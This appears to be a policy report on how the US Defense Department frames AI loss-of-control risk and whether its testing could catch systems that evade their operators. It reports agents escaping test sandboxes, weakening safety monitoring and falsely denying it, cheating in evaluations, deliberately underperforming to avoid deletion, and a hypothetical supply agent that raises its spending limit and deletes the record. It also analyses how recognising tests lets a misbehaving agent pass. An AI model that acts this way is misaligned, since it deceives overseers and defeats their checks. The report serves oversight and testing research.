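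Nobody outside the department seems to know whether the committee has met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that it existed, and no announcement appears to have followed. The department may still have set it up by the deadline, since the law doesn't require it to tell anyone. If it did, the committee should have met two or three times by now, because it has to meet at least every three months.

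The committee's first substantial product is a report of its findings. The deputy secretary must send it to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish all but the classified annex, if there is one. The committee expires at the end of 2027, and no further reports are required.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee has no staff or budget, and that its busy members may send subordinates who have the authority to draft a report but not to settle disagreements. They recommend that Congress keep asking questions, especially after the report arrives. This seems right, because the Responsible AI council lapsed for months when its members were busy, and the steering committee's members are much busier.

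On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee and requested a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days. In the letter, found in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he presents the committee as important to "U.S.-China AI competition". According to Axios (2026), he also repeats a prediction that AI may soon match people at AI research. AI safety researchers worry about this because such systems could improve faster than people can check them. Banks raised the prediction in a letter about keeping ahead of China, which shows how easily the committee could spend most of its time on adversaries.

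### Next year's defense bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act on June 10, 2026. The draft includes rules on manual control and termination that Hillis would have liked. It would also create a repository of incidents, where the department would have to record system failures, "unintended behavior" and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

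The repository could be the most useful provision for detecting escapes from control while they are still minor. A drone that circled harmlessly instead of returning to base would belong in it, though the incident wouldn't count as an unintended engagement. If three drones did the same thing in a year, someone reading the records could look for a common cause. The repository would still depend on people noticing the behavior and reporting it, so an agent that hid its behavior might never appear in it.

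The draft would also require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of how they selected targets. The operational test office would have to check that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. That would be difficult if the office's funding were cut by two-thirds, as the administration's latest budget request proposes.

The committee's draft includes a simpler safeguard for nuclear weapons, which would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. The ban should help whether the AI is broken, hacked or misaligned, so nobody has to work out beforehand which is most likely. The committee didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

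These provisions were not yet law in the fall. The full House had passed its bill, listed as H.R. 8800 in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compared the two bills in mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text. Basumallik and colleagues reviewed the drafts in July and list the main AI subjects as autonomous weapons, procurement and the abilities of adversaries.

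The separate bill from Banks and Gillibrand seems to go further than either defense bill. It would make vendors disclose past misbehavior by their AI systems, although the vendors would be reporting on themselves. The misbehavior it covers is close to a legal description of escape from control.

### Who responded to the 2026 incidents?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' computer systems during tests. Nobody had told the OpenAI agents to do so. Lawmakers and the White House mostly treated the incidents as a matter for civilian agencies.

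In May, Banks wrote to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and State, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about the dangers of advanced AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). On August 5, after the incidents, he wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about AI that had acted on its own, with questions about models that companies had not yet released. The office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) mentions that it took several days to identify an OpenAI model as responsible for an intrusion. Neither letter was addressed to Hegseth, though Banks did write to the Pentagon about China.

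A reasonable explanation is that the models belonged to private companies, the victims were mostly civilian, and the Defense Department doesn't regulate either. But the department buys AI from some of the same companies. It added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on August 31, less than four weeks after Banks's letter to Bessent. The department may have had good reasons to go ahead, since a chatbot for sensitive office work differs from an experimental hacking agent, but it doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the incidents affected its decision.

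The White House's main response, the new Super Intelligence Force, does include a Pentagon official, Emil Michael. He is one of four people President Trump named in early October to lead it. The force has no authority in law (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In mid-October, Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the administration's AI task force, presumably the same body, had formally adopted its charter. Michael could use the position to tell the Pentagon what the civilian side learns about misbehaving AI agents, though he already has many other jobs.

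The official documents may understate how seriously people in the department take the risk. Dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more in a survey published in full as the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) and reported in DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (September 2026). Nearly half of all participants work or have worked for the Defense Department, though that doesn't show how many of the officials who gave those estimates did. The department would expect tests of a new aircraft if a similar share of engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

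### How far the claim holds

| Document | Mentions escape from control? | Requires a test for it? | Makes an office responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON report, 2017 | Only to set it aside | No | No |
| "Governable" principle, 2020 | No, only "unintended behavior" | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No | Partly, through "emergent behavior" in weapons | Only for testing weapons in general |
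| NSM-25, 2024 (rescinded) | Nearly, as "system autonomy" | Voluntary tests of ability | Commerce Department |
| Section 1535, 2025 | Nearly, as human override | No | Steering committee, until the end of 2027 |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Possibly, in one phrase | No | No |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | No, but AI must be steerable and controllable | Not expressly | Only for general testing methods |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft | No, only "unintended behavior" | Partly, for the systems it covers | Operational test office, if it becomes law |

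The department's policy covers AI escaping control, but its testing almost entirely leaves it out. The president requires military AI to be steerable and controllable, and the law requires some of the department's most senior officials to assess whether people can override advanced AI. But none of these documents require the department to find out whether an AI system would try to evade its operators. NSM-25 came closest, but its tests were voluntary, were another department's responsibility, and measured only what a model could do.

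This could change fairly soon. The steering committee might recommend such a test in its January report, or the NSA might already have included one in the methods it had to submit by October. If neither did, officials could still require the test under NSPM-11 without a new law, since it would only check whether a system is as controllable as the president has ordered.

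## Could the existing tests catch a system that resists oversight?

The Defense Department would not need a new definition of risk to start testing whether its AI systems evade their operators. Writing for Apollo Research in October 2025, Pistillo and Stix argued that an AI model that hides misaligned goals already fails the department's standards of reliability and governability. They want the department to use its existing test stages and contracts to look for such models. Apollo Research develops tests of this kind and would probably benefit if the department adopted the idea, but anyone can check the argument against the department's published standards.

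### Hidden goals and the department's standards

The supply agent that raised its own spending limit and deleted the record illustrates the argument. It was unreliable by the department's standards because it did something its operators had forbidden. It also wasn't governable in practice, because it had hidden what it did, so its operators had no reason to shut it off even though they could.

AI safety researchers call this kind of concealment "scheming". Pistillo and Stix point out that a model might scheme even if it has the goals its developer intended, because those goals may conflict with the military's. For example, a model trained to protect privacy might secretly send classified files to its developer or a newspaper if it were used for intelligence work. Officials who worried in 2026 that Anthropic could use Claude to interfere with a war have reason to take this possibility seriously.

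The objection that testers are scarce and should look for faults that have already caused trouble is weaker now than in 2025, because the department has launched Agent Network and AI agents have broken into real computer systems. It was reasonable in 2025, when even Pistillo and Stix wrote that scheming by current models might not pose imminent dangers. They wanted the tests in place before the military gave AI more independence.

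The proposal would add two kinds of test. In one kind, called scheming evaluations, testers would give a model chances to work against its overseers and count how often it took them. They would look for behavior such as lying to users, sabotaging a task, secretly gaining access to forbidden tools, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Pistillo and Stix compare this to a background check. Testers can look for warning signs, but no test can yet prove that a model will behave as intended.

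Control evaluations would test the restrictions on the model, such as a rule that a person must approve important actions. Testers would assume the model was misaligned and check whether the restrictions still prevented serious harm. The department would need these evaluations because a model that shows no sign of scheming may still be capable of it.

Both kinds of test would begin during developmental testing, in a controlled environment. A model that did well enough would move on to operational testing and face similar tests in realistic conditions. It would start with unclassified, low-stakes work such as document automation and gain access to more sensitive systems gradually. If it did something worrying, the operational testers would send the case back to the developmental testers to examine more closely.

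The program office would set the pass criteria beforehand, in the same master plan that covers its other tests. The plan would specify how many tests to run, how much access the testers need and how many incidents are acceptable, possibly none for a model used in war. The criteria would also account for the circumstances of each incident, because a model that lies after testers tell it to pursue a bad goal is less alarming than one that lies unprompted.

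Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that nobody can yet justify a precise threshold, so they would use the numbers mainly to identify models that are clearly unacceptable. But a manager under time pressure could choose lenient numbers. Directive 3000.09 leaves officials similar freedom in judging the risk of unintended engagements.

The department could start without new guidance. In June and July 2025 it signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Such an agreement can lead to a production contract if the prototype meets agreed measures of success. Pistillo and Stix propose including limits on scheming among those measures and refusing a production contract to any model that exceeds those limits. They think this is especially important for models that companies customize for classified work, because outside researchers may never examine them.

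### When a model suspects a test

The zero-failure formula assumes that a system behaves in the test as it does in use. That assumption may not hold for a capable language model, which, unlike a missile, can often tell a test from real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence of this in December 2026. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

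To see how much test awareness could distort results, suppose the Army tests a supply agent that misuses its access in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 96% of tests, it will misbehave in 5% of the 4% of trials it mistakes for real work, so its failure rate in testing will be 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%.

The agent's chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure is 0.998²⁹⁹, or about 55%. It is more likely than not to pass a test meant to show that it is at least 99% reliable, although it is only 95% reliable in service. The result depends heavily on how many tests the agent recognizes:

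| Share of tests recognized | Failure rate in testing | Chance of passing 299 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | Less than one in 4 million |
| 80% | 1% | About 5% |
| 96% | 0.2% | About 55% |
| 99% | 0.05% | About 86% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

At 80% recognition, the test still catches the agent about 95% of the time. Most of the drop in detection comes in the last few percentage points before 100% recognition. More trials can help, and about 1,500 would give the Army a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from the agent that recognizes 96% of tests. But the testers would first have to know they needed that many, and no number of trials would catch an agent that recognized every test.

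However, a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual. AISI's 96% is how often the model considered the possibility of a test. It doesn't show that the model correctly identified 96% of tests or behaved any better in them. The model's suspicions also wouldn't help it tell tests from real work if they were just as frequent in both, which they might be.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving consistently whether or not a model believes it is in a test. Anthropic's investigators used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for signs that awareness had affected its choices. They found fairly strong signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the Army's agent behaved perfectly in 43% of tests and as usual in the rest, it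 would pass the 299 trials only about once in 5,700 attempts.

That calculation is more reassuring than it should be, because a model that is aware of being tested could make a better or worse choice than it usually would. cheema complains that Anthropic has published little or nothing about the direction or size of this effect. A military tester would need to know both to judge how far to trust a passing result.

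Evidence from earlier models suggests that awareness of being tested can improve their behavior. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers reduced their awareness of a test and less when they increased it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. Capability tests can therefore also mislead, because a model may underperform deliberately and appear too weak to be dangerous.

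In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would show it if the risk were higher.

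The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's report, so a deeper investigation might reach a different answer. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as one of its limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This should concern the Pentagon because it wants the latest models within 30 days of release. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are weak, each more capable model needs new evidence of safety, and a military test team will usually know less about the model than the company that built it.

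### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

This was both a reliability failure and misalignment. The agents left the test although OpenAI required them to stay within it, and they sought information about their scores when their developers wanted an honest measure of their skills. The failure of OpenAI's barriers was also an engineering fault, but better barriers would only have stopped the agents from getting out.

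OpenAI described two more cases in October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. These were reliability failures, because a system that weakens required monitoring isn't performing as required. They were less clearly cases of misalignment. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation but said the agents might have been too persistent in following instructions, though persistence doesn't easily explain the false denial.

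*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. These cases were probably both reliability failures and misalignment, but the misalignment was milder than a hidden plan against the operators.

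An incident during AISI's testing provides stronger evidence of misalignment. Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet for a hacking exercise, but in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project.

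AISI's researchers then studied similar situations in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A false belief that the targets were simulated could explain some of the attacks, but not those that the model itself said would harm real people.

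AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it stays within the limits it has been given. Under this definition, reliability and alignment are almost the same, which supports Pistillo and Stix. But the distinction is still useful to engineers because the two problems need different fixes. Correcting a network setting would have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins without making the models any less reckless.

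The models in these incidents seem to have behaved worse because they believed the situation was artificial. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous in a test than it is, as well as safer. Outside testing, an agent at a military headquarters might mistake a real operation for an exercise and take risks it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

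Ordinary testing can catch some of this. If a model misbehaves in nine runs out of 43, ten trials have about a 90% chance of including at least one case. But testers have to examine what the model did as well as whether it succeeded. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its incidents. It found the fourth after discovering that the search had missed some transcripts, and then widened the search to about 481 million.

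The department would also struggle to catch problems that arise before a company delivers a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. This would help the military, but the department would still need to test each system in the setting where troops will use it.

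### Realistic trials, limited permissions and monitoring

Testers can make a test harder to recognize by making it resemble ordinary work. The Army could mix test orders with copies of real ones and run them through the usual software. In the worked example, reducing recognition from 96% to 80% would cut the agent's chance of passing from 55% to about 5%. The armed forces have an advantage because they already hold large exercises that resemble real operations.

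A realistic test must also give the model a chance to do harm, but testers can't safely offer it a real weapon or an enemy's real network. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that convincing tests are hard to build and need constant updating as models get better at noticing them. Testers could also look inside a model for signs of awareness that it doesn't express in words. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings for this reason. The department could ask for such access in its contracts, but it would need specialists to interpret the results.

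Even with these methods, researchers may disagree about what a good result means. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the models' greater awareness that they were being tested.

Limited permissions work whether or not the model recognizes a test. For example, testers can directly check that a supply agent is blocked from raising its spending limit. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its incident, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests.

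An agent can misuse the permissions it needs for its job. For example, an agent that orders supplies could order the wrong ones without breaking any technical limit. An agent that only advises a commander could do harm by leaving out an option. Officers will also want to give useful agents more access over time, and the control evaluations would have to be repeated each time.

Monitoring addresses evaluation awareness more directly because it observes real work. Suppose the supply agent handles 200 orders a week and misuses its access in 5% of them, or about ten. If a monitor detects one in five cases of misuse, and its misses are independent, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of the ten, compared with a 45% chance that the agent fails the 299-trial test.

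The evidence on monitoring is less encouraging than this arithmetic. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A monitor's misses also may not be independent, since an agent that gets one kind of action past the monitor may do so every time.

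Operators can't rely on asking the agent what it did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating during hacking tests tried it at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models about it afterward, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI says such behavior could have very serious consequences in military decision-making. It did not find that more capable models cheated more often, which suggests that training strongly influences cheating and that developers may be able to reduce it.

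Someone must also be able to act on an alert in time. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present doesn't guarantee oversight, because agents can work too fast and in ways that are too hard to follow. If a supply agent keeps raising its spending limit, an operator who catches it within a week is soon enough. If an agent first misbehaves while choosing targets in a battle, the operator may have only seconds to stop it.

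## Why does the Pentagon define AI risk this way, and is it a reasonable choice?

Realistic trials and monitoring cost money and people, and the Defense Department will pay for them only if its officials think that AI systems evading their operators are the department's problem. So far its rules mostly suggest that they don't. No official appears to have explained why in public, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what the department writes and does. Five explanations are plausible, and they predict different things:

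| Explanation | Why officials would overlook escape from control | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The department buys systems against written requirements, so it notices risks that belong to one program and that testers can measure | It makes no rules about things it can't yet measure |
| Accountability | Military law needs a responsible commander, so AI has to count as a tool | Its rules trace every AI failure to a person, a fault or an enemy |
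| Incentives | Officials get more blame for falling behind a rival than for a danger no office owns | It sets deadlines for speed but not for finding this danger |
| Ownership | The problem seems to arise in training, at private companies | It leaves problems that start at vendors to civilian agencies |
| Belief | Officials think the danger is remote | Its policy changes when the evidence does |

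### Requirements and commanders

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, thinks organizations usually ask how a new technology can help with the job they already do. In an interview recorded in July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he recalled that lawyers at his old firm thought the personal computer would be great for word processing. He said the military likewise thinks of AI as something to assist a pilot or an analyst.

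Similarly, defense and intelligence officials told Teddy Collins, who helped write President Biden's 2024 AI memorandum, that they understood AI would be a very big deal, and then described some well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 percent. An office that thinks of AI as a faster way to order supplies will test whether the right supplies arrive, but probably not whether the software has been changing its own spending limit.

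Collins also pointed out that the government used to buy a specialized system for each task, whereas one general-purpose model can do many tasks for many offices. Each office can write requirements for its own task and leave the model's other behavior to somebody else.

Still, the department can make rules about things it doesn't know how to measure. Secretary Pete Hegseth made model "objectivity" a purchasing criterion before anyone had defined it, and he could have done the same for models that evade oversight. Procedure helps to explain why the department hasn't yet addressed this risk, but it didn't prevent officials from doing so.

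Accountability has clearly influenced the department's language. In his half of the assessment he wrote with Nguyen, Michael Horowitz says experts from both parties have argued for years that people must remain responsible for military AI. Directive 3000.09 accordingly defines an operator as a person and lists human error, malfunction and enemy action among the causes of failure. Officials may also worry that talk of disobedient machines would let commanders blame the AI if a drone killed civilians, which a military court should not accept as a defense.

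But armies have always held commanders responsible for soldiers who can disobey, and they prepare for disobedience. A commander who must answer for an AI agent's actions has a strong reason to test beforehand whether it follows orders. Accountability may explain why the department avoids certain words, but it is a poor reason to skip such tests.

### Rivals, vendors and doubts

Danzig compares bureaucracies to AI models, whose decisions depend on numerical weights set in advance. The Army gives weight to land warfare and the Navy to warfare at sea. No service specializes in cyber operations, so the department gives them too little weight in its budgets and promotions. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI escaping control, since no service, budget or career depends on preventing it. Hegseth's strategy measures how fast AI projects deploy their systems but not how often the systems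 fail.

Danzig's interview also contains evidence against this explanation. His main complaint in 2025 was that the department was too slow to adopt AI. He said it was well aware of the technology and needed "to get out of bed." If officials had been that afraid of falling behind a rival, they would presumably have moved sooner.

Accidents can also change military behavior quickly. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, the Army ordered its batteries off automatic mode, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a Navy pilot died. The military would probably also respond quickly to a serious AI escape on one of its networks, but only after the damage was done.

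The ownership explanation fits the way the government divides the work. Biden gave tests of AI autonomy to the Commerce Department, and Trump's June executive order on advanced AI spread the work further. The Congressional Research Service lists the Treasury as leading a voluntary scheme for companies to disclose their models, and the NSA as working on classified benchmarks. The order provides no new money for this work. Vinh Nguyen, in his half of the assessment with Horowitz, describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it didn't design and can't replicate, and customers usually expect the manufacturer to deal with defects.

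However, the department worries about some problems that begin at a manufacturer. For example, it guards against poisoned training data, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nguyen adds that Trump's memorandum brings the testing of AI in-house, whereas Biden's relied on a civilian standards agency. The department seems much more interested in vendors' problems when a person or company might be acting against it than when only the software might be.

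Disbelief in runaway AI explained the Pentagon's definition better a few years ago than it does now. The JASON scientists dismissed runaway AI in 2017, and in 2025 Danzig was skeptical of the idea of artificial general intelligence, expecting AI to improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes Trump administration officials who dismissed national security risks from AI for months, then changed their tone markedly when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

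That is what the belief explanation predicts, but the alarm was over Mythos's hacking abilities, which an enemy could use. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have changed any policy in response to AI agents breaking out of their tests that summer. The survey of current and former officials showed that some did take the danger seriously.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. The department is organized to prepare for enemies and to buy things that do particular jobs, and an AI system that works against its operators without an enemy's help fits neither purpose. Disbelief probably mattered more before 2026 than it does now. This explanation is an inference from public documents, and the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 will be a fair test of it. If the new version still leaves out systems that evade their operators, the reason is unlikely to be that officials don't know of any.

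### Insiders who worried about losing control

Paul Scharre helped write the military's policy on autonomous weapons while working in the Secretary of Defense's office, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think*. He later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines the failure of an autonomous system as "a loss of effective control", meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. This definition covers failures from any cause, including a software bug or a hidden goal.

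According to Scharre, effective control requires that operators can predict what a system will do, including when it will fail, and can correct it if it does something unexpected. The damage from a failure therefore depends on how dangerous the system's task is and how long the system keeps operating before someone stops it.

Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and can fire one every ten seconds, and a fault makes it mistake friendly trucks for enemy ones. If an operator has to approve each shot, the operator may notice the mistake after one missile. If the drone fires by itself and a supervisor needs 40 seconds to notice and stop it, it will fire about four. If nobody is watching, it will fire all eight. If 100 drones run the same software, they could fire 800 missiles at their own side. Scharre called this danger "mass fratricide" and thought it set autonomous weapons apart from weapons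 that wait for a person's approval.

By the same reasoning, a system that hides what it is doing is especially dangerous, because people take longer to correct it, perhaps months longer, so even a fairly harmless task can end in a lot of damage. Scharre doesn't discuss this case. He lists causes of failure including malfunctions, bugs, hacking, human error and changes in the environment, but not a system with goals of its own. He mentions artificial general intelligence only in a footnote, where he says it could bring "potentially more serious challenges" and refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

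Scharre concluded that testing and training can make accidents rarer but can't eliminate them. The parts of a complicated system interact in too many ways for anyone to check them all, and when parts affect one another quickly, a small fault can spread before people understand it. He recommended keeping people involved in decisions wherever possible, partly so someone could stop a failing weapon.

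Some researchers are more hopeful. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flawed purchasing and software development contribute to military accidents, mentions the Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which have excellent safety records despite their complexity. Researchers credit such organizations with deferring to experts and learning from failures. The Pentagon could do the same with AI, but it would first have to record small failures, including cases where an agent got around a restriction without hurting anyone.

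In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig went further than Scharre, predicting that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions. He was writing about synthetic biology and autonomous systems as well as AI, and he expected accidents, sabotage and many kinds of unplanned effects. He treated a hostile military AI as only an extreme case. In his interview with Breaking Defense, he said that error is "as important as malevolence".

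Danzig thought the pursuit of technological superiority would make accidents more likely. Superiority helps deter attacks, but it can't deter accidents. Rivals also copy new technologies quickly, and may have lower standards and less money for safety. Even if the United States stayed ahead, it would then face more dangerous machines, held by more rivals.

He also had little faith in keeping a "human in the loop". A commander in a modern battle sees the enemy mostly through screens, so all the information the commander uses to approve an attack may come from a computer. If the software has confused construction workers carrying pipes with insurgents carrying rocket launchers, the commander will probably confuse them too. Scharre's main safeguard is therefore weaker when the person approving the attack has no independent source of information.

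Danzig wanted the military to shift some effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and to design systems that fail less badly and recover faster. He also suggested built-in off switches and agreements with rivals such as China and Russia. The report shows that a respected former official could take loss of control very seriously while thinking mostly about ordinary mistakes. Its advice would also help against misaligned AI, since a system is less dangerous if people can shut it down and recover from its failures, whatever their cause.

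### Reasons to keep the definition narrow

A narrow definition gives testers something they can check. An officer can establish whether a drone hit the wrong vehicle, and a contract can limit how often that may happen. Setting a pass mark for hidden goals is much harder, as Pistillo and Stix acknowledge. A vague rule could also be worse than no rule, because a vendor might satisfy it with a reassuring document.

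The department also has a clear mission to fight and deter wars. It has no general power to regulate AI companies, and few people would want the military to decide which models civilians may use. If every agency took responsibility for every danger from AI, they would all compete for the same few experts. The Pentagon already struggles to staff its own Responsible AI office.

Ordinary failures have already killed people, including in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In a far deadlier civilian case in 2009, a sensor fault switched off the autopilot of Air France Flight 447, the junior pilot at the controls reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. None of the AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 is known to have killed anyone.

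Today's models also make many ordinary mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from early 2025, so newer models may do better. But a military tester with one month would probably find more faults by checking a model's facts than by looking for secret plans.

### What a narrow definition misses

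The department uses these models for work as dangerous as targeting in war. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That is one target every 86 seconds, so ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes to check each one. Nobody has reported that Claude worked against its operators, but officers working at that pace would have had little chance to notice if it had left out a target or changed the order for reasons of its own.

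On May 1, 2026, the department also increased the number of AI vendors authorized on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having more vendors makes it less likely that a single bad model will affect everything, but it also gives the department's overstretched evaluators more models to understand.

An escape could do more harm in the military than almost anywhere else. An agent that raises its own spending limit at a furniture company may cost it some money. The same behavior on a military network could expose secrets or leave troops without ammunition, and an enemy might take advantage before anyone found the cause. Many military offices might also use the same model, so a fault could appear in all of them at once, much as it would in Scharre's drones.

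Another reason to act early is that controlling a technology after people have come to depend on it is extremely expensive and may be impossible, as CNAS showed with the example of insecure computer networks. The Pentagon wants its people to depend on AI as soon as possible. Once a headquarters has reorganized its work around an agent, switching the agent off for a month of tests will be much harder than at the start.

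The narrow definition was a reasonable choice when autonomous weapons mostly followed fixed rules, and it's still a good basis for judging those weapons. It leaves out too much for AI agents with access to networks. The department could fix most of this without adopting a theory about machine goals. It could require every agent to stay within its permissions, accept correction and leave an accurate record of what it did, and count how often each agent fails to do so. These requirements would be about as testable as the rule against hitting the wrong vehicle. They wouldn't catch an agent that recognized every test and behaved well only during tests, but they would give people monitoring agents in real use specific failures to look for.

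### Has talk of distant dangers weakened safety?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, think the AI safety movement has made military AI less safe. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of risk in nuclear power. Starr thought experts should measure risks and a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

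No public body has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and West write that AI companies and safety organizations have set their own standards instead, and have justified them by citing an arms race with China and "speculative" threats to human existence. They call this "safety revisionism" because it uses the terms of safety engineering with new, looser meanings.

Their best example is the "safety case", which in engineering traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have applied the term to much broader claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining a catastrophe or saying what probability of one would be acceptable. An official who knows the term from engineering may think that an AI product has met the same standard.

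Under the established standards, the strictest of four common safety levels allows a protective function to fail no more than once in 10,000 uses. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take 29,956 trials without a failure. The 299-trial test meets only the minimum for the second-lowest level.

Khlaaf and West also object to testing general abilities. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular rules, and they have no test for vehicles in general. A model's score on a set of puzzles is likewise weak evidence of whether it can choose targets. They criticize Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's former group on generative AI, for evaluating broad capabilities instead of starting from military safety methods. The department followed the task force with an office for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

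Much of this is persuasive. Systems should be tested for their actual use, and vague promises about catastrophe are no substitute. Khlaaf and West also make a shrewd point about politics. In a speech in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future, and that building things such as reliable power plants would. But power plants are reliable largely because engineers worried about safety. If politicians now associate "safety" with science fiction, they can more easily cut ordinary testing too.

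The claim that speculative dangers caused the weakening is harder to support. Hegseth's January strategy did the most to loosen the Pentagon's rules, and he justified it by the need for speed and military advantage, not by any threat to human existence. The officials who loosened the rules had shown little interest in the AI safety movement's concerns. Khlaaf and West could reply that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons make the race seem more urgent. That is probably true of some of those people, but it supports Khlaaf and West's criticism of the arms race more than their criticism of misalignment research.

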